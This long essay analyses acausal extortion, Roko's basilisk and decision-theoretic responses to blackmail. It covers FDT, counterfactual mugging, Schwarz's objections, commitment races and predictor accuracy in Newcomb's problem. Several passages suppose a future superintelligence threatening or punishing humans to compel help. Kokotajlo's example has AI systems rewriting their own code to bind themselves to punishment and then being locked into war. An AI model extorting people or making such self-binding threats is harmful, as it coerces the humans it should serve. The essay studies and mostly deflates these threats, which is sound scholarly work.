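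The victim also has no reason to try to understand her blackmailer, because doing so would only give him the incentive he lacks. Two players who want to cooperate, by contrast, will both work to make themselves understood. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his angry first reply to Roko in 2010. He wrote that a distant blackmailer would have a motive to follow through only if the victim thought about the blackmailer in sufficient detail, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so.

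He also said there were further obstacles, which he wouldn't describe in case someone found a way around them. Some worried readers have found this reassuring and others suspicious. His claim can't count for much either way, because nobody can examine obstacles he hasn't described.

Raemon, a moderator of the site, wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* in 2023. About once a month, a new user would arrive in distress about the basilisk or something like it. Raemon quotes Yudkowsky's statement and adds that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI requires modeling it in great detail, which might take a brain the size of a planet. A human who vaguely imagines a future AI has not done this and can't do it by accident.

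Raemon also argues on practical grounds that thinking about such threats is either risky, in which case it is better to stop, or not risky, in which case worrying is a waste of time. This shows that more study is a poor remedy, but it doesn't show that the threats are empty, and it won't fully reassure someone who fears that she has already thought too much. In Raemon's experience, no explanation satisfied these users for long, because each one left them wondering about an exception. Raemon instead suggests sleep, exercise, a couple of long conversations with a friend, and a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts persist. Raemon calls these suggestions first guesses, but also mentions knowing roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't troubled by it.

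The case for a bluff is stronger from the threatener's side. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be a good judge of how much a person in its past could have known about it. Suppose it looks back at someone who once pictured an AI that punishes. She would have pictured the same thing whether or not it went on to punish anybody, so her sensitivity was zero, and punishing her would not be worth even a small amount of resources. Her uncertainty about whether she had understood the argument doesn't change this, because the AI can tell that her choice did not depend on its later conduct.

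### Whether a rough model is enough

Someone who still takes the threat seriously may object that high resolution is too strict a requirement. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a strong chess program will usually give up a pawn before a queen, even if they can't predict its moves. Similarly, Alice may need to know only the small part of Bob's mind that determines whether he punishes, and that part might be an argument simple enough for her to follow.

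A rough model of someone can be enough to predict their behavior. A woman who knows only that her brother holds grudges can still predict something about what he will do if she misses his wedding. Her prediction is sensitive to what he is like because it is based on how he has acted over the years she has watched him. If he were more forgiving, she would have different memories of him and expect something different.

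Alice has no such evidence about Bob. She can infer that he would want her money and would want her to expect punishment, but a pretender would want both too. The chess comparison makes the threat less credible. People can predict that the program will protect its queen because this helps it win, and the same reasoning from Bob's aims predicts that he will keep his $100.

A more careful version of the objection is that Alice and Bob may both follow the same short argument and be bound by its conclusion. If the argument is sound, Bob must accept it and punish. If he can set it aside, it was never sound, and Alice was wrong to fear it. But Alice has to know which is the case. An argument that seems complete to her may be one step in longer reasoning that ends with Bob saving his money. To rule that out, she would have to know about the parts of his mind that she left out of her model.

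The objection does show that the required sensitivity depends on how much punishing Alice costs Bob. At $100, it was five percentage points. At ten cents, a difference of five thousandths of a percentage point would be enough. A superintelligence might lose very little by punishing, so someone defending the bluff view has to argue that a human's picture of the threatener doesn't vary at all with what the threatener would do, or varies so slightly that even a tiny loss outweighs it. Showing that humans understand such minds badly isn't enough. The stronger claim seems right for an AI that nobody has built or observed, because its later decision could have shaped the picture only through the victim's own reasoning about it.

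### Small probabilities and a famous threat

Even if Bob is probably bluffing, Alice may think it is worth paying to avoid a small chance of a terrible harm. If the punishment were as bad as losing $100 million, being 0.001% confident that paying would prevent it would be enough to justify leaving Bob his $1,000. People who make this argument add that the basilisk is less far-fetched than a mugger with magic powers, because many experts expect someone to build a superintelligence.

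The doubt is about whether a powerful AI would carry out the threat, not whether one will exist. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that a future AI will harm her whatever she does, and a 0.001% chance that one will harm her only if she refuses. Her risk is then 1.001% if she refuses and 1% if she complies. Only the 0.001% bears on her choice, because she faces the larger risk either way, and it covers only those AIs that would spend resources on a punishment that gains them nothing.

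Raising the stakes doesn't make such agents more likely either. Alice would pay more to avoid a worse punishment, but Bob benefits from her fear without having to punish her. If she is so cautious that she pays every threatener she can imagine, pretenders collect the same amount from her as punishers do. Her sensitivity is then zero, as it would be if she never paid anyone.

These points lower the probability but do not determine by how much, so Alice still faces the problem that Pascal's mugging raises about very low credences.

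Another reply is that the basilisk might be a focal point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Two friends who lose each other in a city, for example, may both go to the main station. The basilisk is by far the best-known acausal threat, and its demand is easy to guess because an agent can pursue most goals more easily if it exists. A victim and a future AI might therefore converge on it without communicating.

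The basilisk's fame can help the victim know what the threatener wants, but it doesn't give the threatener a reason to carry out the threat. The two friends both gain by going to the station, while an AI at the focal point still saves resources by not punishing. The AI would also find a record of people rejecting the argument, so if the basilisk's history makes any response stand out, it is ignoring the threat.

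### Threateners who want opposite things

Alice can imagine threateners besides Bob. One might punish her for helping Bob exist, perhaps because it is his rival. Another might punish anybody who gives in to threats. She can't satisfy them all. As in the "many muggers" answer to Pascal's mugging, their demands cancel out if she has no reason to think one threatener more likely than another.

As with the two opposite predictors in Newcomb's problem, only the difference between her credences matters. Suppose complying costs $1,000, and she gives 0.01% credence to a threatener who would punish refusal and 0.0095% to one who would punish compliance just as severely. If the punishment is as bad as losing $100 million, complying reduces her expected loss from punishment by $500, which is less than it costs, so she should refuse. If it is as bad as losing $100 billion, the reduction is $500,000 and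 she should comply.

The obvious reply to the cancellation argument is that not knowing which of two threateners is likelier doesn't make them equally likely. There even seems to be a reason to think Bob is likelier, since wanting to exist is a common aim, while punishing people for helping somebody else to exist looks like a peculiar one.

A motive to deter people from helping Bob seems less peculiar when several AIs might be built. Whatever makes one of them more likely makes the others less likely, so each of the others has the same kind of motive to deter that help as Bob has to demand it. People who fear the basilisk sometimes answer that the AIs could agree to extort humans jointly. Perhaps they could, but then Alice would need to know the terms of an agreement among minds she has never observed, and which of her actions would comply with it.

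The cancellation argument concerns only the difference between complying and refusing. It doesn't imply that somebody will punish people whatever they do, though some find the multiplication of threateners alarming because it seems to. The likelihood of any punishment is a separate question, and the bluff argument applies equally to all the threateners. Cancellation works best as a supplement to the bluff argument, because on its own it requires unknown quantities to balance, which becomes harder to defend as the stakes rise.

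### Critch's "Acausal Normalcy"

The researcher Andrew Critch objects to the picture of one victim facing one threatener. In "Acausal Normalcy," which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* excerpts, he argues that civilizations with no causal contact wouldn't usually reach agreements by simulating each other, because a simulation of someone who is simulating you has to contain another simulation, and so on. Writing arguments or proofs about each other takes much less computation.

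One of his examples is a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Write ☐x for "there is a proof of x," and let x be the statement that everyone in some group keeps a certain norm. Suppose the members will keep it provided there is a proof that ☐x implies x. In symbols, ☐(☐x → x) → x. It follows that they keep the norm:

1. If x is true, then "☐x → x" is true as well, because anything implies a true statement.
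2. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore extend it into a proof of "☐x → x."
3. The members act on such a proof, so if there is a proof of x, then x is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of "☐x → x."
5. The members act on that proof too, so x is true.

The reasoning takes only a few lines, and no agent simulates another. This weakens one support for the bluff argument, since it suggests that checking another agent need not take enormous computing power. But steps 3 and 5 depend on knowing what the members will do when they have a particular proof. Alice would need to know the corresponding fact about Bob, which she can't establish without his code.

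Critch also thinks that bargaining with a single distant party is inefficient, and that a civilization would do better to ask what many others would value or tolerate. It could also help shape the shared norms by refusing certain kinds of trade. He compares this to moral philosophy, which already asks what reflective beings in general could agree on. Raemon adds that humans probably can't take part in such a society yet, and that if they could, they would be like a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships.

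If something like this is right, a would-be extortionist has to consider more than one frightened human, because others may object to extortion and refuse to deal with an extortionist. It is hard to say how much protection this offers. The adults might apply their norms only among themselves, much as people extend few of theirs to animals. They would also have to detect or predict a breach in a place they can't observe. Raemon calls the topic unsettled and recommends it partly because it is healthier for an anxious person to think about, which seems a fair estimate of its value here.

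### When a threatener has a reason to punish

The bluff argument depends partly on the threatener being unable to commit himself where the victim can see it. If Bob already existed and could show Alice a machine that would punish her automatically, his later reluctance to pay the $100 wouldn't matter. The same would be true if a group published an AI's code, including a rule for punishing, before their victims had to choose. A secret commitment wouldn't help Bob, because it couldn't affect Alice's choice.

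Another is that he gains nothing from a reputation. A gang that collects protection money may burn down the shop of an owner who refused, at some cost and with no hope of payment from her, because the neighbors will see the fire. Suppose Bob will later demand $1,000 from each of 50 other victims, all of whom will hear what he did to Alice. Spending $100 to punish her pays for itself if it raises each one's chance of paying by more than 0.2 percentage points. Roko's AI can't gain in this way from the people who could have helped create it, since the time for that has passed for all of them. To intimidate others later, it could threaten them directly.

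The argument also assumes that the predictor would rather not punish. An agent who enjoyed punishing, or who valued carrying out threats for its own sake, would need no further incentive. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, doubts that an AI would come to value keeping its promises in this way. Even if training on kept deals left a superintelligence with some lasting preference, it argues, that preference would probably be something strange that didn't amount to keeping deals as humans understand them. The superintelligence would also have no practical reason to honor a deal made in its early days. Anyone who accepts this about promised rewards should be equally doubtful about threatened punishments, since the AI gains no more from carrying them out.

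Finally, this argument applies only if the victim can't inspect the threatener. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that this reason for dismissing it would no longer apply once advanced AIs exist. Two AI systems that could inspect each other's code would be in Alice and Bob's original position. If Alice can see that the threat is real, she can't dismiss it as a bluff, and she would have to refuse because refusing is the better policy.

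## Whether a policy of refusal or payment needs verification

Even an agent who can see that a threat is real may do better by refusing. A blackmailer who predicts his victims gains nothing by threatening someone who won't pay, so an agent who would refuse should receive few threats. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory both build on this point. Under both, an agent chooses the policy she would want a predictor to find in her, and follows it even when it looks costly at the time. On this view she refuses blackmail and keeps bargains that benefit her, and she doesn't seem to need evidence about the particular blackmailer. But which policy is better depends on how well blackmailers can tell payers from refusers, and she needs some basis for estimating that.

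### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. In the virus case, a CDT agent pays once the researcher has deployed the virus. An agent that selects policies compares "always pay" with "always refuse" before taking any observation into account, which is why theorists call this approach updateless. The researcher deploys the virus only against agents that will pay, so an agent that always refuses loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses, even if it sees a deployed virus. It acts as if it couldn't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction of what it would do if it saw one.

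A CDT agent would like to have this policy, and would pay for a way to bind itself before the researcher reads its code. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the agent can rewrite itself only after the researcher has its original code. A CDT agent believes it can no longer influence what the researcher concludes from that code, so it thinks rewriting itself could only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. It might pay as much as $49 million to avoid rewriting itself. An FDT agent treats its own decision and the one the researcher reads off from the code as the same decision, so it refuses in both versions. A CDT agent that can't find out when the blackmailer formed his opinion of it can't tell whether binding itself is worthwhile, while the date doesn't affect an FDT agent's decision.

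These cases assume a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares relax that assumption in their own version, where the demand is $1,000 and refusing costs the victim $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even after receiving a letter sent by mistake. If the error rate were 0.11%, a refuser would lose $1,100 on average and the FDT agent would pay. (They print the second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the average loss would then be $110.) So FDT doesn't always recommend refusing blackmail, and in this case a change of 0.02 percentage points in the blackmailer's error rate is enough to reverse its advice.

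### The condition for refusing

Let a be the probability that a blackmailer threatens an agent who would pay, and b the probability that he threatens one who would refuse. The demand costs her d and the threatened harm costs her H. If she refuses, he carries out the threat with probability e. Assume that paying always prevents the harm. Then:

- A policy of paying costs a × d on average.
- A policy of refusing costs b × e × H on average.

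Refusal is the better policy when b × e × H is less than a × d. Dividing both sides by a × e × H gives b/a < d/(e × H). With d = 1, H = 100 and e = 1, refusal is better only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a hundredth as often as payers. If he threatens half the payers, he must threaten fewer than one refuser in 200 for refusal to be better.

| Demand and harm | Refusal is better if b/a is below (e = 1) | Refusal is better if b/a is below (e = 0.1) |
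|---|---|---|
| $100 million to avoid losing $150 million | 67% | 667% |
| $1 to avoid losing $100 | 1% | 10% |
| $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| $1 to avoid losing $100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The figure of 667% means that refusing is better than paying even against a blackmailer who threatens everybody alike. This is true whenever e × H is less than d, so an agent with good reason to think that threats are bluffs can refuse without knowing the blackmailer's skill.

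When the threats are real, a small doubt about the blackmailer's accuracy can make paying the better policy. Suppose that, before any threat arrives, the agent is 98% sure that the blackmailer is a perfect predictor who threatens every payer and no refuser, and gives the other 2% to the possibility that he threatens everyone. Then a, the probability of a threat if her policy is to pay, is 1, and b, the probability if her policy is to refuse, is 0.02. With a demand of 1 and a harm of 100, her expected loss is 2 if she refuses and 1 if she pays, so she should pay. She would need to be more than 99% sure of the blackmailer's accuracy for refusing to be better, whereas an evidentialist can take one box in Newcomb's problem with only a slight credence that the predictor is accurate.

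Such doubts matter much less when the bargain is good. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and takes her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. If the fee is $1,000 and she values her life at $1,000,000, a policy of paying is worthwhile if it raises her chance of rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points. She can therefore be nearly certain that the driver rescues everybody and still have reason to pay. This means that an agent who knows almost nothing about predictors has a reason to pay small sums to both rescuers and blackmailers. To justify treating them differently, the agent needs evidence that blackmailers are good at identifying people who would refuse to pay and leave them alone.

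She may get some of that evidence from the blackmailer's motives, without inspecting his methods. In the $1,000 case, carrying out the threat would incriminate him too, and he would lose as much as she would. He gains $1,000 from each payer he threatens and loses $1,000,000 on each refuser. If half of his possible victims would refuse, he loses money unless he threatens payers at least a thousand times as often as refusers. Refusing becomes her better policy at that same ratio. If only 1% would refuse, he can threaten refusers about a tenth as often as payers and still break even, and she would do better to pay. Refusal is therefore safer when many other people refuse. A blackmailer who loses nothing by carrying out his threats has no such reason to avoid threatening refusers, so she would need other evidence that he avoids them.

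The condition also assumes that a blackmailer who is paid makes no further demands. If one payment leads to nine more demands, a policy of paying costs ten times as much, so the blackmailer can threaten refusers ten times as often before paying becomes the better policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

The updateless view faces a harder test when paying could have benefited the agent only in a situation that never arose. In *Counterfactual mugging*, Nesov imagines that Omega, a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails and now asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay after tails. She will never meet Omega again, and her decision will have no other effects.

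Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, though paying looks pointless once the coin has landed. If the agent had known about the game in time, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the toss. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she does what she would have bound herself to do.

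One reader in the discussion describes a symmetrical version that makes the policy look less strange. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result. An agent who pays ends up $9,900 richer either way, while one who refuses because the other result didn't happen always ends up with nothing.

In both versions Omega is known to be honest. One reader asked how to verify that it is Omega "and not a drunk in a bar". Another dismissed such difficulties as irrelevant to the problem, which is reasonable if the problem is only a test of decision theories. They are relevant to anyone who wants to adopt the policy. Let g be the agent's credence, before she meets anyone, that the mugger she will meet is genuine and predicts perfectly. Otherwise he is a fraud who always reports tails and never pays. If her policy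 is to pay:

- A genuine mugger is worth $4,950 to her on average.
- A fraud costs her $100 every time.

A policy of paying is therefore worth g × $4,950 − (1 − g) × $100, which equals g × $5,050 − $100. This is positive when g is more than 100/5,050, or about 1.98%.

A genuine mugger asks for money only after tails, while a fraud always asks, so being asked should lower the agent's credence that the mugger is genuine. If she began at 1.98%, she should now be at 1%. If she is updateless, she should still pay, because the policy was worth adopting at 1.98%. Someone who judges the mugger only when he asks should compare her credence with 1%, because using the 1.98% threshold then would count the evidence against him twice.

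The 2% threshold falls as the promise grows. If a mugger says he would have paid $1,000,000, the agent needs a credence of only about 0.02% that he is genuine, so policy selection doesn't protect her from Pascal's mugging. A policy of paying may also attract frauds. The expected gain from meeting one genuine mugger covers the losses from 49 frauds. If people learn that she pays, and 50 frauds approach her for every genuine mugger, she loses money. Her credence then has to account for how her policy affects who approaches her.

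Readers of the post also invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Because No-mega pays every time and Omega pays only after heads, No-mega cancels the advantage of paying even if it is only about half as likely as Omega. One reader replied that Omega certainly exists once it has appeared, while No-mega remains almost impossible. This reply works in Nesov's version because the agent knows that Omega is honest. If she can't verify the mugger's claims, she learns only that somebody wants $100, which doesn't establish that Omega exists.

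### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the policy view even when the agent knows how accurate the blackmailer is. He imagines a woman who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting his victims, but not infallible. She is certain she will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

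A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the victim can't assume she is real. The blackmailer must predict what she would do if he threatened her, and she may be the hypothetical person in that prediction. If she refuses, she probably is hypothetical, because he rarely threatens real people who would refuse. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understood the point about predictions but saw no argument that it should affect which choice is rational. He is right about the victim in his example, who has a real letter from a blackmailer who made a mistake, but the updateless argument doesn't require her to doubt that she is real. It requires her only to accept that the best policy sometimes has a bad result and that she should keep to it even then. Schwarz denies that she should keep to it, though he concedes that neither side can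 prove its case from neutral premises.

The two sides also measure success differently. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should care about the lifetime total, but points out that it depends on the environment, where somebody might, for example, punish agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, since no theory is safe from a predictor who punishes people for using it. An agent who can't verify what a predictor is responding to may not know whether her own case is fair.

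In 2022 a commenter named James objected that Schwarz had misread FDT, which does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that some blackmailers must still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay $1. Both are right, and the inequality shows how reliable the blackmailer must be. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and he always carries out his threats, refusal is better only if he threatens refusers less than once for every 100,000 times he threatens payers. Hardly anyone could have evidence for such a ratio. Schwarz's example is still a problem for FDT as a theory of rational choice, but an FDT agent who had only the blackmailer's word for his accuracy would pay the dollar, as Schwarz recommends.

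Another of Schwarz's examples depends on a belief that the agent can't easily check. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to not existing. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children. James replied that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that his example requires only a reason to believe that the choices matched. If Schwarz is right, FDT can recommend a choice that makes the agent miserable because of an unverified belief about someone else's reasoning.

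Schwarz restated a third case, which came from a reader. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back and says that on Monday she predicted FDT would tell him to return it, which amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. In Schwarz's version Fred believes her, so if he follows FDT he returns the $9, because $11 is better than $10. If he were unsure, returning the money would leave him with $11 either way, while keeping it would leave him with $10 if the story is true and $20 if it is false. He should then adopt a policy of returning it only if he is at least 90% confident in stories like Alice's. This threshold is much higher than the 2% in counterfactual mugging, because Alice claims to have given him only $10 extra and wants $9 of it back.

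Schwarz proposes a different way to deter blackmailers. An agent can follow CDT and have "a vengeful streak", so that she would rather suffer the harm than give in. If the demand is 1 and the harm is 100, she has to hate giving in at least as much as losing another 99. A blackmailer who can see this will leave her alone, and she doesn't need to reason about hypothetical versions of herself. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

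James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy for achieving them. A more practical problem is that a vengeful agent refuses everyone who threatens her, including blackmailers who threaten people at random. She doesn't check how well a blackmailer discriminates, but whoever made her vengeful should have. An engineer who builds vengeful agents for a world of indiscriminate blackmailers will see them repeatedly suffer a harm of 100 to avoid paying 1. Building such an agent is worthwhile only if the inequality that justifies a policy of refusal holds.

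### Whether people can bind themselves

A policy of refusal also requires the agent to stick to it. Pruss (2015) points out that an agent who has adopted a policy of refusing blackmail could drop it once she is threatened, and would then have a reason to do so. A blackmailer who foresees this will threaten her anyway. Pruss suggests treating a commitment as a change in what the agent values, so that she has something to lose by breaking it. This is close to Schwarz's proposal.

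If an agent can bind herself, it isn't clear that she still makes a choice when the time comes. Schwarz argues in another post that someone who has bound herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem is carrying out a plan she can no longer change, not making a decision. On his account, a rational agent may end up with one box, but she can't rationally decide to take only one while she is free to take both.

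People can bind themselves in some ways, such as by contract, but a private resolution is easy to break. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) recalls resolving to be updateless after learning of the idea, and is now glad that the resolution did not bind him. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This could have gone very badly if she had been able to commit to it.

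Even a resolution that holds may be useless if nobody else can see it. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which Row moves first and Column second. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gains by defecting whatever Row does. Row foresees this and defects too, so they get 2 each, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. If Column resolves to cooperate but Row can't tell, Row still defects and Column gets 1, Column's worst result. A victim who has resolved to refuse faces the same problem if the blackmailer can't tell her from other victims. He threatens her as often as he threatens payers, so b equals a, and she suffers the harm as well. A refuser therefore needs the blackmailer to be able to verify something about her,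 however little she can verify about him.

### When both sides commit

The case for refusal assumes that the blackmailer responds to the victim's policy. He could instead commit to threatening everyone and to carrying out every threat, whatever his victims have resolved. Suppose the demand is 1, the harm to the victim is 100, and carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer 10. Each cell gives the victim's payoff and then his:

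| | He threatens everyone | He threatens only those he expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Victim always refuses | −100, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Victim always pays | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

If the victim commits to refusing first and the blackmailer knows it, he does best by leaving her alone. If he commits to blackmailing first and she knows it, she does best by paying. Each therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit without knowing what the other has done, they end up in the top left cell. An FDT agent has no automatic advantage here, because the blackmailer can remove her reason for refusing by ignoring predictions.

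Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race and compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. He describes agents who care only about the consequences of their choices as bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and give in to anyone who has already committed. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, so an agent can lose by thinking too long about what the other side will do. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little.

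Well-meant commitments can also lead to conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they disagree about how much one side may fairly demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war. He thinks such commitments are more dangerous for AI systems than for people, because a system could make one by altering its own code and could more easily convince others that it was binding. He doesn't claim that war is the likely outcome.

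*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post in which ASI means artificial superintelligence, is more optimistic. It starts from the same observation, that whoever commits first gains too much, and considers whether both sides could commit before looking at each other's commitments. This would remove the advantage of being first. The commitments would also have to be compatible, because removing that advantage wouldn't by itself keep a committed refuser and a committed blackmailer out of the top left cell. Each side would also need some assurance that the other had not already looked. Otherwise, a blackmailer who had secretly predicted that his victim would adapt to whatever he did could commit to threatening everyone and expect her to pay.

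## Whether an unchecked track record is evidence about one's own case

An agent facing blackmail or Newcomb's problem needs an estimate of the predictor's accuracy, and she will usually get it from a record of past predictions. She then has to infer from other people's games how likely the predictor is to be right about her. That inference can be wrong even when every entry in the record is true, and it is much weaker when the predictor supplies the record.

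### Overall accuracy and accuracy given the choice

The blanket forecaster described earlier, which predicts two-boxing for everyone, can truthfully advertise a 99% record if 99% of players take both boxes, although it is wrong about every one-boxer. The 99% is an average of two different accuracies. Let t be the share of players who take one box, R₁ the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and R₂ its accuracy for two-boxers. Then:

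overall accuracy = t × R₁ + (1 − t) × R₂

When only 1% of players take one box (t = 1%), the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers, R₁, hardly affects its overall accuracy, A. The predictor may have made all its mistakes about one-boxers, so R₁ could be as low as 1 − (1 − A)/t, or zero if that is negative. If A is 99%, R₁ could be zero when 1% of players take one box, but it must be at least 90% when 10% do and at least 98% when half do.

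In *Newcomb's many problems*, Levi (1978) took the usual description of the predictor to be a claim about overall accuracy. He concluded that the problem has no determinate solution, because EDT requires the accuracy for each choice. Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, since that measures the predictor's skill and not the mix of players it met. This is a good way to repair the thought experiment, but it doesn't help an agent who has heard only "99%" and can't ask for the accuracy for each choice.

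If she can get separate accuracy figures for one-boxers and two-boxers, she can check whether R₁ and R₂ add up to more than 1. If the forecasts are unrelated to the choices, the total is always 1. For example, a predictor that picks 70% of people at random and forecasts two-boxing for them will be right about 70% of the two-boxers and 30% of the one-boxers. Any excess over 1 is a sign of skill, and with the usual prizes an evidentialist needs a total of only 1.001 to take one box.

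By this test, a predictor with a much worse record can be far more useful as evidence. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow describes an evil genius who is right only about 60% of the time, whichever choice people make. Her two accuracies add up to 1.2. With Newcomb's usual prizes, EDT would favor one-boxing by $199,000 against her, but two-boxing by $1,000 against the blanket forecaster with the 99% record.

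A blanket forecast can still be evidence for an agent who doesn't know which choice is more common. In a version that Neal calls impersonal, the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody, based on what most people do, and so fills every opaque box or none. Suppose that a player knows that either 90% or 10% of people take one box, thinks the two equally likely, and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that she belongs to a mostly one-boxing population, and so that the million is there, is

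(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If she takes both, the same reasoning makes it 90% likely that the box is empty. Her probabilities are therefore the same as if she faced a predictor who had studied her and was right 90% of the time, although this one is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone else. Neal thinks she should take both boxes, but EDT seems to imply that she should take only one. Levi's distinction matters most to an agent who knows, or could find out, that nearly everybody takes both, because she can work out that the box is empty whichever choice she makes.

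*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford 2010) argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are analyzing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls how likely each forecast is given the agent's choice, and the agent controls only how likely she is to make each choice. In the two-boxer's game, the agent can choose independently of the forecast, and the predictor controls only the forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two descriptions conflict. If the predictor is more than 50% accurate, and equally accurate for both choices, the agent's choice can be independent of the forecast only if she is certain to choose one way. For instance, if she would take both boxes three times in four whatever the forecast, no predictor can be right every time.

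Neal objects that the two-boxer's game, as Wolpert and Benford describe it, leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the problem. A forecast can also be correlated with a choice that has no effect on it, because both may depend on what the agent was like beforehand. That seems right, so a two-boxer doesn't have to deny the correlation. But Wolpert and Benford's result does apply to an agent who insists that her choice is independent of the forecast. She is denying that the predictor's accuracy applies to her, and needs a reason for thinking so.

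### What makes the record apply to her

Besides strong evidence for R, Neal requires that nothing else the agent knows should change her own probability that the prediction is correct. In symbols, where C means that the prediction is correct and B is everything she knows:

Pr(C | she takes one box, B) = Pr(C | she takes both, B) = R

In practice Neal allows these probabilities to differ slightly from R, but an agent who thinks herself unusual can doubt that the equation holds for her even roughly. How far she can take this doubt depends on how many mistakes the predictor makes, since those mistakes may all have involved people like her. Suppose her type makes up a share s of the players who make each choice. The earlier formula for R₁, with s in place of t, gives the lowest accuracy that the predictor could have for her type:

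| Her type's share of players | Lowest possible accuracy if R is 90% | Lowest possible accuracy if R is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 50% | 99.95% |
| 5% | 0% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

A predictor with a 90% record could still be wrong about every player of a type that includes one player in twenty. If the record is 99.99%, even someone whose type includes one player in a thousand knows that the predictor is right about at least 90% of players of that type. She could dismiss the record completely only if her type included no more than one player in 10,000.

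These are the worst cases, and an agent who merely doesn't know how well the predictor reads her type should expect something milder. Neal calculated the effect for a predictor that is 70% accurate overall. He imagines a player who knows that there are two kinds of people and which kind she is, but has no idea how either kind tends to choose. If the two kinds are equally common, her probability that the prediction is correct stays at 70%. If her kind makes up 80% of the population, it rises to about 73%, and if her kind makes up only 20%, it falls to about 56%. This is because the predictor almost certainly had to read the larger group fairly well to reach 70%, but needed little skill at reading the smaller one. Even at about 56%, one-boxing's expected payoff under EDT is more than $120,000 higher.

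To discount the predictor's record, a player needs some reason to think that what sets her apart from past players affects either her choice or the predictor's ability to foresee it. Years spent writing about Newcomb's problem might do that, but a rare blood type is unlikely to. Being the only member of her type is not enough, because every past player could also have described herself in enough detail to be unique, and if the record is genuine, the predictor was right about 90% of them.

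Sometimes she does have such a reason. In Neal's example, half the players use a random device that gives them a 0.8 probability of taking one box, and the other half use one that gives them a 0.2 probability. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee what the device will select, is right 80% of the time for each choice. A player who has decided on the 0.8 probability knows that the predictor has put her in the first group and filled the box. Once the device selects an option, she therefore knows whether the prediction was correct: it was if the device selects one box, and it wasn't if the device selects both. The 80% figure is true of the players as a whole, but it doesn't help her with either choice.

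The philosopher Reuben Stern suggests more broadly, in one of the essays that Gallow reviews, that anyone who thinks she ought to take the extra money should also think that she may be unpredictable. On this view, to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to her, she is one of the few people whose choice the predictor cannot foresee. Gallow accepts that EDT would then tell her to take the money, but denies that this settles the dispute with CDT, whose followers would take it whether or not anyone could predict them.

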